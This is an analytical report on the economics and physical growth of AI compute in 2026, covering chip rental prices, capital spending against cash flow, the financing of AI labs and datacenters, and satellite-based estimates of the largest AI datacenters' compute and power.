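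SpaceX cut its price for small clusters of Blackwell chips from about $15 per GPU-hour to $10–12. Elon Musk confirmed this but said prices for the large clusters used to train big models were still rising. SpaceX rents out such clusters, so he has an interest in saying so. Still, the two trends are compatible, because a startup can sublet a few hundred GPUs, but a laboratory can't easily assemble 100,000 networked chips from such leases. The surplus may therefore hurt small cloud companies well before it affects the largest datacenters.

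### Will more efficient models reduce demand?

AI companies keep finding ways to get the same result with less computing. Epoch AI finds that the cost of inference at a fixed level of performance has fallen by a factor of 9 to 900 a year, depending on the level. If each task takes a tenth of the compute, total demand for compute, and with it the need for datacenters, would fall only if the number of tasks grew less than tenfold.

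Whether it does depends on how strongly customers respond to lower prices. Economists measure this with the price elasticity of demand, ε. If elasticity is constant and nothing else changes:

new use = old use × (old price ÷ new price)^ε

new spending = old spending × (old price ÷ new price)^(ε − 1)

Suppose customers buy a million tasks a month at $1 each. A new model then does each task with a tenth of the compute, and the price falls to 10 cents.

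| Elasticity | Tasks per month | Spending per month | Compute needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3.2 million | $320,000 | 0.32 times as much |
| 1 | 10 million | $1 million | the same |
| 1.5 | 32 million | $3.2 million | 3.2 times as much |

Spending and compute change by the same factor here because the price of a task and the compute it uses both fall tenfold. If the elasticity of demand is above 1, cheaper tasks lead to more spending and more compute use. If it is below 1, customers run more tasks but spend less in total, and some chips become idle.

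Demand is more elastic for some uses than others. A company that already translates all its contracts won't have ten times as many to translate because the price fell. But a company that wouldn't pay $1 to check each change to its software for security flaws might check every change several times if each check cost 10 cents.

Putting Amazon's Bedrock figures into the formula gives an elasticity of about 3.2, which is much too high to take at face value. Spending by large corporate customers grew nearly sevenfold in a year while tokens grew nearly 17-fold, so the average price per token fell by a factor of 2.4 if both figures described the same customers. But the token figure covers the whole service. Models also got better and agents created new uses, which would have increased demand even at the old price.

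Bedrock shows that the average price fell much more slowly than the price of a fixed level of performance. Customers who could get last year's quality for a ninth of the price often buy this year's better model instead, and a fixed-quality price index leaves out that switch.

Total spending has not fallen so far. OpenAI and Anthropic's combined revenue grew more than fourfold in 2025. If the elasticity was only 0.5 and prices fell ninefold, cheaper tasks alone would have cut spending to a third, and better models and new customers would have had to increase demand about 14-fold to produce that growth. Either customers respond strongly to price, or better models increase demand a great deal. The efficiency objection is more serious if elasticity is low and models stop improving, because then only the spread of AI to new customers would offset the savings.

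Meta says its Muse AI takes a great deal of compute to run, and expects to make it more than 10 times as cost-efficient within a year (Fitzgerald, 2026, *Follow the CAPEX*). If each use then takes a tenth of the compute, Meta will need half as much compute for Muse if people use it 5 times as much, and twice as much if they use it 20 times as much. Meta is counting on the savings to make Muse profitable, but it also plans to keep increasing its spending on datacenters.

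While chips are scarce, an efficiency gain mostly shortens the queue for them. A cloud company that needs half as many chips for one customer can rent the rest to another who was waiting. Efficiency gains can reduce the number of installed chips only once the queue is gone. That makes November's fall in rents more important, because it may be a sign that the queue is shrinking.

AI labs compete to have the best model, so when training becomes more efficient, they usually train a better model instead of spending less. They would cut training budgets only if a better model no longer brought in enough extra revenue.

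### Capital spending has passed cash flow

Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft spent over $210 billion on capital projects in the third quarter of 2026, which Fitzgerald calculates is 84% more than a year earlier. They now plan to spend $720–740 billion over the year, up from the roughly $640 billion they planned in January. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports that investment in computing infrastructure reached 1.4% of US GDP in the first quarter, double its earlier share.

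Through most of the boom, these companies paid for datacenters out of operating cash flow, the cash left from customers' payments after running costs. In June 2026, Epoch AI compared operating cash flow with capital spending at Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle. It fitted exponential trends to figures from regulatory filings for the second quarter of 2023 through the first quarter of 2026. Cash flow was growing by about 23% a year and capital spending by about 70%, so spending was on track to pass cash flow around the third quarter of 2026.

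That forecast was right. *Big Tech Now Spends More on AI Than It Brings In* (Ehsan, 2026) gives the totals for January to September. The 2025 figures below for operating cash flow and capital spending are calculated from Ehsan's percentages.

| January to September, five companies | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Operating cash flow | $422 billion | $543 billion |
| Capital spending | $279 billion | $557 billion |
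| Free cash flow (the difference) | $144 billion | –$14 billion |
| Dividends and share buybacks | $116 billion | $51 billion |

Spending doubled while cash flow grew 29%, and the gap was widest at the end of the period. In the third quarter, free cash flow was about –$33.5 billion at Amazon, –$9.1 billion at Alphabet, –$2.1 billion at Meta and $18.6 billion at Microsoft.

Epoch AI's dates for individual companies were too late. It expected Alphabet to turn negative in early 2027 and Meta in the third quarter of 2027, but both were already negative by the third quarter of 2026. Alphabet's deficit includes a $5.2 billion EU fine and the cost of stockpiling TPUs, so its underlying position is better than the quarter's figure. But spending grew faster than Epoch AI's trend, which explains much more of the overall change than the fine and the TPUs do.

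A company can be profitable while its free cash flow is negative, because it pays for a server upfront but deducts the cost from profit over the server's life, which Google estimates at six years. All five companies were still profitable when Epoch AI did its analysis.

The money has to come from somewhere else. The five companies cut share buybacks from $82 billion to $14 billion, which freed $68 billion, but they can't do that again. They have also turned to investors. Alphabet raised about $12 billion from share sales and $29 billion from debt in the third quarter. Microsoft sold $25 billion of bonds in October, its first dollar bonds since 2017. Meta still had $82 billion in cash and securities, and is creating a new class of shares that it could sell without weakening Mark Zuckerberg's control, according to *Meta joins Big Tech's negative free cash flow club* (Phillips, 2026).

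Fitzgerald thinks the four largest spenders will probably spend $1 trillion in 2027, and Yicai cites an industry expectation of $1.3 trillion. If the five companies' cash flow grows by another 29%, it will be about $930 billion. They would then have to find roughly $70–370 billion from savings, lenders and shareholders. For comparison, Alphabet and Microsoft alone were worth over $7 trillion in October. S&P expects six large builders, including SpaceX, to have negative cash flow in 2026 and 2027 and to recover by 2029.

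Investors will probably supply the money for 2027, but they have become more demanding. Alphabet's shares fell more than 12% in a day after its October results, even though its cloud revenue had doubled. As Phillips points out, the boom now depends on whether investors are willing to fund it.

### Borrowing against future demand

AI companies such as Anthropic don't have decades of profits to borrow against. When Anthropic announced a $50 billion plan for American computing infrastructure in November 2025, its annualized revenue was below $9 billion. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) traces nearly $50 billion of debt connected to that plan.

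About $34.5 billion of it pays for more than a gigawatt of Google's TPU systems. Investors led by Apollo-managed funds lend the money to a company that exists only for this deal. The company buys the racks in stages and leases them to Anthropic for five years, and Anthropic's payments repay the lenders. If Anthropic defaults, Broadcom can take over the lease or arrange a sale of the racks, and it covers most of the remaining losses.

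| Part of the debt | Amount | Interest | Broadcom's support |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | $6 billion | 1 point above US Treasury yields | Yes |
| A2 | $24 billion | 5.75% | Yes |
| B | $4.5 billion | 8.5% | No |

Some investors were willing to lend without Broadcom's support, but they wanted 2.75 percentage points more interest than on A2, partly because B lenders get their money back last.

Developers at five sites are borrowing another $15.2 billion, or about $10.6 million per MW, to construct the buildings for 1,428 MW of IT capacity. The cloud company Fluidstack will rent the capacity and Anthropic will use it. Google covers part of the losses if Fluidstack stops paying. The capacity is split among sites of 168 to 430 MW because each developer already controlled a location with a power connection, and building at all five at once is faster than waiting for one company to develop them.

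Anthropic's growth has made these deals much easier to afford. At 6% interest, repaying $34.5 billion over five years costs about $8 billion a year. That is nearly all of Anthropic's annual revenue at its late-2025 rate, but about an eighth at its third-quarter rate.

Epoch AI concludes that financing is unlikely to be the immediate limit on frontier compute. That seems right for deals of this size. More have followed, including a preliminary $36 billion package for TPUs (Forkast) and a partnership in which Macquarie and Singapore's sovereign wealth fund GIC will own datacenters and lease them to Anthropic (Macquarie, 2026).

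The case study is weaker evidence about the much larger sums to come. Broadcom, Apollo and Blackstone want their platform to support more than 20 GW of deployments through 2028. At $34.5 billion per gigawatt, the chips alone for 20 GW would cost about $690 billion. Epoch AI also wrote in August, before the rise in financing costs that 财联社 reports.

Guarantees from suppliers make loans cheaper, but they also expose the supplier to losses if its customer can't pay. Nvidia will guarantee roughly $105 billion of OpenAI's rent and power payments at an 8 GW site in Ohio, according to The Signal (2026), and will be the site's only chip supplier. If demand for AI fell short of expectations, Nvidia might have to pay OpenAI's rent just as its own sales were falling. Shilov (2026), in *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion*, puts Nvidia's total commitments to suppliers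 and customers at $540 billion, more than a year of its current revenue.

### Can revenue catch up?

AI revenue has grown fast enough to justify a lot of borrowing. OpenAI and Anthropic's combined revenue rate tripled in 2024, grew more than fourfold in 2025, and grew 3.5-fold in the first eight months of 2026, according to You and Bye. The total overstates what the two companies keep, because Anthropic counts the full price of sales through cloud platforms while OpenAI counts only its share.

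More recent figures are mixed. Fortune (November 2026), in *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, reported that Anthropic's quarterly revenue was $17 billion, up from $1.4 billion a year earlier. Quarterly growth slowed from about 144% in the second quarter to 47% in the third, though growing 47% every quarter would still multiply revenue by 4.7 in a year. Anthropic also had an operating loss of $567 million, after an operating profit in the second quarter.

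OpenAI's position looks less favorable. Its annual revenue rate was about $50 billion at the end of November and had hardly changed in two months, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in Fortune's *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating* (December 2026). OpenAI says it is growing rapidly. Two months is a short period, and Anthropic may be winning some of OpenAI's customers, in which case demand for compute has shifted to Anthropic rather than stopped growing.

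Anthropic's filing also shows about $895 billion of future spending commitments, mostly for computing and infrastructure. That is about 13 times its annualized third-quarter revenue. Spread evenly over five years, the payments would be $179 billion a year, or 2.6 times that revenue. Anthropic's annualized revenue would reach $179 billion in under eight months if it grew 47% a quarter, or in about two and a half years if it grew 50% a year. The company would also have to pay its staff and other costs.

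You and Bye describe two possibilities for revenue growth. Coding agents may have produced a temporary burst, like the one after ChatGPT's release, when OpenAI's revenue grew more than tenfold in 2023 and then threefold in 2024. Or each improvement in AI may open up new kinds of work, so that growth continues as long as models improve. They expect revenue to grow for a while even if progress stops, as more people adopt existing models.

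### Have companies built too much?

Exponential View, cited by You and Bye, estimates that the whole generative AI industry was earning about $175 billion a year in June 2026. The four largest spenders alone will invest more than four times that much in 2026.

This comparison exaggerates the problem, because companies use what they buy for years. Google says about 65% of its third-quarter technical investment went to servers and networking, and 35% to datacenters, which last 7 to 40 years. At that split, if servers last six years and buildings 20, $730 billion of investment loses about $92 billion in value a year. Another $1 trillion in 2027 would raise the annual loss to about $220 billion. Industry revenue would have to grow about 16% a year to match that by the end of 2027, and considerably faster to pay for electricity, staff and older chips as well. Some of the investment also supports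 advertising and ordinary cloud services, which have their own revenue.

The result depends on how long chips stay useful. If servers last only four years, the annual cost rises to about $310 billion. The investor Michael Burry has argued that large technology companies overstate their profits by assuming their chips will last longer than they will. The H100's rising rental price in September was evidence against this, because it showed that four-year-old chips were still valuable. But old chips are valuable mainly when new ones are scarce. Burry thinks the price decline reported in November has only begun. If he is right, older chips will probably lose value fastest.

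Suppliers and the largest buyers are still planning for growth. Nvidia raised its growth forecast for fiscal 2028, which covers most of 2027, from 70% to about 75% (Kerravala, 2026, *What we learned from Nvidia's first earnings call without Jensen Huang*). Amazon expects its cloud revenue to grow more than 40% in both 2027 and 2028. These companies can see orders that outsiders can't, but many come from AI companies that have to borrow or raise money to pay for them. If lenders lost confidence, orders could shrink quickly.

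The evidence for general overbuilding is still weak. Cloud sales are growing quickly, and Microsoft spent less than planned only because suppliers were late. The November surplus seems to have come partly from an export order, and so far it has mainly affected smaller clusters. A fall in rents for large training clusters would be a much stronger sign that builders had overestimated demand. But capital spending can't keep doubling while cash flow grows by 29%. If spending doubled again in 2027, the five companies would spend about 60% more than their operating cash flow. Unless AI revenue makes cash flow grow much faster, spending growth will have to slow by 2028, even if customers still want more compute.

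## How fast has the compute in the largest datacenters grown?

Compute in the largest AI datacenter grew from 100,000 H100e in September 2024 to 1,475,000 at the end of November 2026. This is about 3.3-fold growth a year, or a doubling every seven months. From 2019 to early 2025, compute in the leading systems grew about 2.5-fold a year. In both periods, most of the growth came from using more power and the rest from more efficient chips.

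### Leading systems from 2019 to early 2025

The longest series comes from Pilz and colleagues, who searched company announcements, a ranking of supercomputers and a database of notable AI models. To be included, a system had to use AI chips, sit on a single campus and have at least 1% of the performance of the world's best system at the time. They fitted exponential trends to the 57 well-documented systems that ranked in the world's top ten when they started running.

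| Property of the leading systems | Growth per year | 90% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Performance in 16-bit arithmetic | 2.5-fold | 2.4–2.7 |
| Number of chips | 1.6-fold | 1.5–1.8 |
| Performance per chip | 1.6-fold | 1.5–1.7 |
| Power | 2.0-fold | |
| Hardware cost | 1.9-fold | |

Performance per chip grew faster in these systems than in AI chips generally, where it improved about 1.4-fold a year. This is probably because the owners of leading systems mostly bought the best chips available. The leading company systems grew 2.7-fold a year, compared with 1.9-fold for the leading systems owned by governments and universities.

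The narrow confidence intervals only describe how well the trend fits the systems in the dataset. Pilz and colleagues estimate that their dataset covers 10–20% of the world's AI supercomputer capacity and about half of the systems used for the 25 largest training runs. The intervals don't account for the possibility that the missing systems grew at a different rate.

The performance of the leading system also grew more slowly than that of the top ten. In early 2019 the leader was Summit, a scientific machine at Oak Ridge National Laboratory with 27,648 Nvidia chips. In March 2025 it was xAI's Colossus, which had over 50 times Summit's performance. That is growth of about 1.9-fold a year over six years. Power grew from 13 MW at Summit to 280 MW at Colossus, or about 1.6-fold a year, according to Epoch AI. Summit was well above the trend for its time, so a comparison that starts with it shows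 slower growth. Pilz and colleagues couldn't tell whether such early machines were really that far ahead or whether the dataset was missing other large systems.

### From cooling fans to compute

Since 2024, the best public measurements have come from satellite images. Nearly all the electricity that chips use turns into heat, so the cooling equipment outside a building indicates how much power the computers inside can use. Epoch AI's *Methodology* explains how to estimate that power from the cooling equipment.

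An analyst first identifies the type of cooling equipment and counts the units and their fans. A statistical model based on the specifications of hundreds of cooling products then estimates how much heat each unit can remove. For example, one Google building in Omaha has seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 meters across. The model estimates their total cooling capacity at 210.5 MW. A permit for the site lists a water flow of 144,480 gallons per minute, which converts to about 212 MW.

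The next step is to estimate the power available to the computing equipment:

IT power = heat removed per unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

The overhead allows for heat from lighting and power supplies. To get from power to chips, Epoch AI divides again:

number of chips = IT power ÷ (power per chip × overhead for servers, storage and networking)

Outsiders usually don't know which chips a datacenter contains. Epoch AI infers the type from what the owner was buying about three months earlier, so it assumes a Google site that opened in early 2026 has a mix of two recent TPU generations.

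The amount of compute a datacenter can run on a given amount of power depends heavily on the type of chip. The first 110,000 GPUs at Colossus 2 needed 210 MW for their servers, according to the owner's stock-market filing. Adding Epoch AI's standard 14% for storage and networking gives about 2.2 kilowatts per GPU, so 100 MW of IT power supports about 46,000 GPUs, or 116,000 H100e. If the building had the same H100s as the first phase of Colossus 1, 100 MW would support only about 72,000 H100e. An analyst who measured the cooling perfectly but guessed the wrong generation of chip could be off by 60%.

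Cooling adds uncertainty because the same equipment can remove anywhere from half to twice as much heat as the model predicts, depending on how the operator runs it. The model's estimates have ranged from 77% to 118% of reference values from other sources, but Epoch AI adjusted the model using those same values, so the comparison isn't an independent test.

Mistaking one type of equipment for another can cause much larger errors. When Epoch AI treated the air-cooled condensers at Microsoft's Wisconsin site as cooling towers, it estimated 1.5 GW for a building far too small to use that much. The model doesn't work on Amazon's standard buildings, which have no obvious fans outside, so estimates for them have to rely on permits, company statements and chip counts.

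### The record from Colossus 1 to Colossus 2

The table combines record holders from Epoch AI's June 2026 analysis with its later estimates for Colossus 2.

| Date | Largest site by compute | H100e |
|---|---|---|
| September 2, 2024 | Colossus 1 | 100,000 |
| February 17, 2025 | Colossus 1 | 200,000 |
| June 23, 2025 | New Carlisle (Amazon) | 300,000 |
| October 14, 2025 | Fairwater Atlanta (Microsoft) | 370,000 |
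| December 23, 2025 | New Carlisle | 470,000 |
| February 27, 2026 | Prometheus (Meta) | 490,000 |
| March 23, 2026 | New Carlisle | 690,000 |
| May 28, 2026 | Prometheus | 760,000 |
| June 15, 2026 | Colossus 2 | 1,112,000 |
| November 30, 2026 | Colossus 2 | 1,475,000 |

xAI built Colossus 1 inside a former Electrolux building in Memphis. Epoch AI's *Colossus 1* dates the start of construction to April 2024, only a little over four months before the site had 100,000 H100s. xAI doubled the number of chips by February 2025 and added 30,000 B200s in July, which brought the total to 276,000 H100e.

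Colossus 1 then temporarily lost capacity. In September 2025, satellite images showed that xAI had removed some of the chillers, and a new electrical substation didn't seem to be connected yet. Epoch AI lowered its estimate to 209,000 H100e until November, when it expected the substation to supply power. Anthropic, which agreed in May 2026 to use the whole site, gave the site's size as more than 220,000 GPUs and 300 MW. That is close to Epoch AI's figures of 230,000 GPUs and 340 MW.

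Colossus 2 grew even faster. According to Epoch AI, crews began clearing land in February 2025, and the site had 278,000 H100e by October, 556,000 by April 2026 and 1,112,000 by June. That made it the largest datacenter by compute, but New Carlisle still had more power capacity. In early November, Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* listed New Carlisle at 1,037 MW and Colossus 2 at 946 MW. By the end of the month, Epoch AI put Colossus 2 at 1,246 MW, so it is now the largest by both measures.

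Cleanview's *Colossus 1 & 2* partly supports these estimates. It counts about 1,300 MW of generating capacity at Colossus 2, with more under construction. That would cover the 946 MW estimated in June, even if cooling and other overhead added a third. The November estimate of 1,246 MW would leave almost no power for cooling, so it is plausible only if some of the new generators were running by then. TMTPost's *马斯克：Colossus 2数据中心IT电力容量将在约30天内翻倍* reports that Elon Musk promised on December 6 that the site's IT power would double in about 30 days.

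### How certain is the seven-month doubling?

The first and last rows of the table are enough to calculate a doubling time:

doubling time = months elapsed ÷ log₂(final compute ÷ initial compute)

Compute grew 14.75-fold in 26.9 months, doubling every 6.9 months on average. The doubling time depends somewhat on the dates used, because sites grow in jumps. It is 6.2 months if the period ends in June 2026, just after Colossus 2 took the record, and 7.5 months if it ends in early November, before the site's next expansion.

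Epoch AI used more of the data for its own estimate. In June 2026, it fitted an exponential trend to ten record-setting points from August 2024 onward and got growth of 3.3-fold a year. Ten points is a small sample, and each point is uncertain. Epoch AI expects its estimate for a record holder to be within a factor of 1.3 of the true compute, and within three months of the true date, about 80% of the time.

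To see how much this matters, Epoch AI randomly varied the compute and dates 1,000 times, each time picking out the record holders again and refitting the trend. The middle 90% of results ranged from 2.3- to 5.1-fold growth a year, or a doubling every 10 to 5 months. Epoch AI calls this an illustrative range, not a confidence interval. It doesn't account for the possibility that a large site is missing from the data. True growth would be slower than estimated if the missing site was from 2024, and faster if it was from 2026.

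The order of the record holders is less certain than the trend. Prometheus passed New Carlisle in February 2026 by about 4%, far less than the likely error in either estimate. But the first and last points in the series, Colossus 1 and Colossus 2, are among the best documented because their owner disclosed how many chips it had installed. Even if both estimates were off by a factor of 1.3 in opposite directions, compute would still have grown between 2.6- and 4.2-fold a year.

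The trend also fits the months since June well. Colossus 2 was about a third above the trend line when it became the largest datacenter, but extending the line to the end of November gives about 1.4 million H100e, close to Colossus 2's 1.475 million.

Growth has probably sped up since the period that Pilz and colleagues studied, but by less than the gap between the headline figures. If the record had grown 2.5-fold a year from September 2024, it would have reached about 780,000 H100e by the end of November 2026, roughly half the actual figure. However, 2.5-fold is inside Epoch AI's simulated range, and the two studies measure different things. Pilz and colleagues tracked new entries to the top ten, including government machines, while Epoch AI tracked only the largest site. Pilz and colleagues' 2.7-fold rate for companies is a fairer comparison, because every record holder since 2024 has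 belonged to a company.

### More power or better chips?

A site's compute equals its power times its compute per watt, so the growth rates of the two multiply. In September 2026, Epoch AI found that the record for IT power had doubled every ten months since mid-2024:

growth in power = 2^(12 ÷ 10) ≈ 2.3-fold a year

growth in compute per watt ≈ 3.3 ÷ 2.3 ≈ 1.4-fold a year

The two trends start within a few months of each other but end at slightly different times, because Epoch AI published the power trend almost three months after the compute trend. A bigger difficulty is that different sites often held the compute and power records. From June to early November 2026, for example, dividing one record by the other would have compared Colossus 2's chips with New Carlisle's power.

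Following only the compute record avoids this problem, because each site's compute and power then have the same date.

| | Colossus 1, September 2024 | Colossus 2, November 2026 | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute | 100,000 H100e | 1,475,000 H100e | 3.3-fold |
| IT power | 139 MW | 1,246 MW | 2.7-fold |
| Power per H100e | 1,390 W | 845 W | 1.25-fold improvement |

By this measure, compute per watt improved 1.25-fold a year instead of 1.4-fold. The two results may differ because another site, with less efficient chips, used more power than Colossus 1 in 2024 but had less compute. Working back from 1,246 MW at 2.3-fold growth a year gives about 190 MW for September 2024, well above Colossus 1's 139 MW.

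Pilz and colleagues found a rate of 1.34-fold for 2019 to 2025, which lies between these two figures, so there is little sign that chips started improving faster after 2024. Compute grew faster mainly because companies brought more power to a single site.

On a logarithmic scale, where growth factors add up, rising power accounts for about 70% of the growth in the largest datacenter's compute if compute per watt improved 1.4-fold a year, and about 80% if it improved 1.25-fold. Better chips account for a larger share if growth is divided into the number of chips and the compute of each chip. A B200 or B300 has about 2.5 times the peak compute of an H100, so Colossus 2 would have about 580,000 of them, nearly six times as many chips as Colossus 1 had at first. The number of chips therefore grew about 2.2-fold a year and the compute of each chip 1.5-fold. Compute per chip grew faster than compute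 per watt because the newer chips also use more electricity.

### Horinger, where chips stayed scarce

China offers a rough comparison, because US export controls have kept many of the best chips and much of the HBM out of the country. *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) uses satellite images to estimate the compute at one of China's largest AI datacenters, a Huawei campus in Inner Mongolia. The images show four buildings with dense cooling equipment. Blurred colors show that fans were turning at three of them, so those three were running.

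Cottier and Bye estimate that Horinger has 105,000 of Huawei's Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 older ones. Together the chips provide about 81,000 H100e, with a 90% confidence interval of 36,000 to 141,000. That is now 5.5% of Colossus 2's compute, down from about 7% before Colossus 2 expanded in November.

Horinger has less power than Colossus 2 and gets less compute from each watt. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* estimates its IT power at 170 MW, so it needs about 2,100 watts per H100e, two and a half times as much as Colossus 2. If its chips were as efficient as those in Colossus 2, the same power would support about 200,000 H100e. The rest of the gap in compute is due to Colossus 2 having seven times as much power.

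A chip shortage is a plausible reason for both differences. Huawei had sold 907,000 Ascend 910Cs by the end of March 2026, according to Cottier and Bye. At 0.76 H100e each, that is about 690,000 H100e, less than half of what Colossus 2 has now. HBM seems to be the main limit on Huawei's output. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia has 73 times as much usable HBM as Huawei in 2026, and that the gap will narrow to 11 times by 2028 as Chinese production increases.

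Weak demand doesn't explain the gap. *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply* (Shilov, 2026) reported in September that Huawei had put off selling its AI chips abroad because it couldn't make enough for Chinese customers. A general lack of datacenters is also an unlikely explanation. *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom* (Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi, 2026) counts more than 24 GW of datacenter capacity in China. Most of it may be unsuitable for dense racks of AI chips, but Huawei built four suitable buildings at Horinger alone.

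There are other possible explanations, though:

- Huawei spreads its chips over many sites. Horinger had only about 11% of the 910Cs sold, so Huawei and its customers could have built a much larger site if they had wanted one.
- Chinese companies also use chips from other countries. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates that China has access to about an eighth of the world's AI compute, including chips that it rents abroad through the cloud. Renting reduces the need for a giant site at home.
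- Software for Chinese chips is less reliable. Epoch AI's *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute* expects Chinese developers to prefer Western chips for training when they can get them. That weakens the case for a huge training site full of Ascend chips.

Horinger may not be China's largest site either. Epoch AI's June data listed 130,000 H100e at Alibaba's Zhangbei datacenter, but in November Cottier and Bye named only two other Chinese sites as likely to match or slightly exceed Horinger. Even 130,000 H100e would be 9% of Colossus 2's compute.

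Horinger has grown quickly despite restricted chip supply. Its compute rose from 19,000 H100e in June 2025 to 81,000 in August 2026, doubling about every seven months, the same rate as the world record. Any site grows fast in percentage terms while it fills its first few buildings, so Horinger's growth rate is a poor guide to China as a whole. The comparison is better evidence that scarce chips keep China's largest sites small than that they slow each site's growth.

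### Chip supply or demand?

A company could in theory build a record-breaking site by outbidding everyone else for chips, even if the world's supply didn't grow. The largest site's share of all AI compute indicates how much this happened. The table uses the estimates of total sales from earlier sections. For 2026, it uses an assumed 2.5-fold increase in sales, the same annual rate as since 2024 in You's *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*.

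| Date | AI compute sold worldwide to date | Largest site | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of 2024 | 6.7 million H100e | 100,000 H100e | 1.5% |
| End of 2025 | 20 million H100e | 470,000 H100e | 2.4% |
| End of November 2026 | about 50 million H100e | 1,475,000 H100e | 3% |

World compute grew about 7.5-fold over these 23 months, and the largest site's share of it doubled. Most of the growth in the largest site's compute therefore matched growth in the world total. The increase in share may be partly due to the choice of start date, because Colossus 1 doubled in size seven weeks later. If world compute had stayed at 6.7 million H100e, a site as large as Colossus 2 would have needed 22% of all the AI chips ever sold, which no company could easily have bought.

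Emberson's *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* estimates that the world's AI compute has grown 3.3-fold a year since 2022, the same rate as the record for the largest datacenter. The match is mostly a coincidence, because the worldwide average includes the 2023 surge in chip sales.

More chips reached the market both because manufacturers could make more and because customers wanted more. Prices help to separate the two, because extra supply lowers them and extra demand raises them. In the data from Pilz and colleagues, performance grew 2.5-fold a year and hardware cost 1.9-fold, so a dollar bought about 1.3 times as much compute each year. Falling prices alone would have increased purchases by an amount that depends on the price elasticity of demand:

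| Elasticity | Growth from lower prices alone | Further growth needed from stronger demand |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.15-fold a year | 2.2-fold |
| 1 | 1.3-fold | 1.9-fold |
| 1.5 | 1.5-fold | 1.7-fold |
| 3.3 | 2.5-fold | none |

Unless buyers respond very strongly to prices, most of the growth must have come from buyers wanting more compute at any given price. This calculation is rough because it treats the owners of leading systems as the whole market. It also assumes that they could buy as much as they wanted at the going price, which wasn't true in 2023, when there were long queues for chips. Demand was therefore even stronger than the amount installed suggests.

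Demand alone couldn't have produced this growth either. With a fixed supply of chips, a few companies could have built larger sites only by taking chips from others. Most of the growth required both demand and a growing supply of chips, so it makes little sense to assign each a share, such as 60% for demand and 40% for supply.

From 2023 to 2025, packaging and memory limited how many chips manufacturers could deliver, so supply set the yearly pace of growth. Strong demand gave manufacturers a reason to expand and the owners of the largest sites a reason to spend much more. At Epoch AI's standard cost of $38 billion per gigawatt, Colossus 2 cost about $47 billion by the end of November 2026, compared with $5.3 billion for the first phase of Colossus 1.

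## How fast is the number of large datacenters growing?

The number of AI datacenters with at least 100 MW of IT power rose from 6 at the end of 2024 to 23 a year later and 46 in early September 2026, according to Epoch AI's data. The number of larger sites grew even faster, while the capacity of datacenters of all kinds grew much more slowly. Developers will probably build only about half of the giant projects they announce.

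### Counts of datacenters of every kind

Pilz and Heim estimated in 2023 that the world had about 500 datacenters above 10 MW, including about 140 above 100 MW. To estimate the number above 100 MW, they added up the sites that big technology companies reported and checked the result against the power consumption of all datacenters. They used that number to estimate that there were about 400 sites between 10 and 100 MW, which an industry expert thought was the right order of magnitude. Their range for the total, 335 to 1,325, is the sum of the ranges for the two groups.

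If the threshold is only 0.1 MW, the estimate rises to 10,000–30,000 datacenters. That range may be too narrow. One directory listed about 2,200 colocation facilities, which rent space to other companies, and another listed more than 8,500. If colocation makes up 40% of all datacenters, the total is about 5,500 based on the first directory and more than 21,250 based on the second.

Newer counts use other definitions. *US Data Center Capacity Will 'Double' Despite 'Local' Concerns* (Haranas, 2026) links to a 2025 count of 1,300 hyperscale datacenters, but "hyperscale" has no fixed minimum size. The same article reports that Synergy Research Group, a market research firm, knows of more than 700 planned US datacenters with 45 GW of capacity. They average only about 64 MW each. Synergy expects US capacity to double in three years, which is growth of about 26% a year.

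IDCA's *Global Data Center Report (2026)* puts the power use of the world's datacenters at 67.7 GW, up 36% in two years. AI datacenters are growing much faster, but most datacenters still do other work, such as storing files and hosting websites.

### Why the length of Epoch AI's list is misleading

In late November 2026, Epoch AI's list covered 99 AI datacenters with a combined 15.7 GW of IT power and 20.4 GW of facility power, up from 13 datacenters a year earlier. Most of that increase came from finding more sites and expanding the list beyond the United States.

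| Date | Sites on the list | Share of the world's AI compute |
|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | 13 | about 17% |
| March–June 2026 | 56 | 26% |
| September 2026 | 86 | 44% |
| Late November–early December 2026 | 99 | 46% |

The first row comes from Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025), which covered 2.5 million of roughly 15 million H100e worldwide. By September, the list had 13.9 million, according to Globaia (2026), which republishes the data. At 44% coverage, that implies about 32 million worldwide. The compute on the list therefore grew 5.6-fold in ten months, with a factor of about 2.1 coming from growth in the world's compute and 2.6 from better coverage.

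Epoch AI finds sites through company announcements, news, social media and satellite images. It often finds one site while studying another, as when it discovered Amazon and Microsoft sites near Meta's Prometheus site in New Albany, Ohio. It mostly includes sites that opened in 2024 or later and will have roughly 100 MW of IT power when complete, with a lower threshold outside the United States. Small sites are easy to miss, and together they could have a lot of compute. The 46% figure is therefore uncertain, with a 90% confidence interval of 30% to 79%.

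### Counting sites by when they opened

A better method is to choose a minimum size and count the sites that had reached it by each date. When Epoch AI discovers an older site, the site counts from the date it opened, not the date Epoch AI found it. The table uses this method with Epoch AI's September data for power and its June data for compute.

| Minimum size | End of 2024 | End of 2025 | 2026 |
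|---|---|---|---|
| 100 MW | 6 | 23 | 46 (September 4) |
| 300 MW | 0 | 4 | 10 (September 4) |
| 500 MW | 0 | 1 | 4 (September 4) |
| 100,000 H100e | 1 | 11 | 24 (June 11) |
| 300,000 H100e | 0 | 2 | 7 (June 11) |

The compute rows leave out a test entry that repeats the figures for Google's Omaha site. They also leave out Alibaba's Zhangbei site in China, which had 130,000 H100e in the June data. Epoch AI later cut that figure to 32,000, with Nvidia's weak H20 chips there. Zhangbei still has 169 MW, so it counts as large by power but not by compute.

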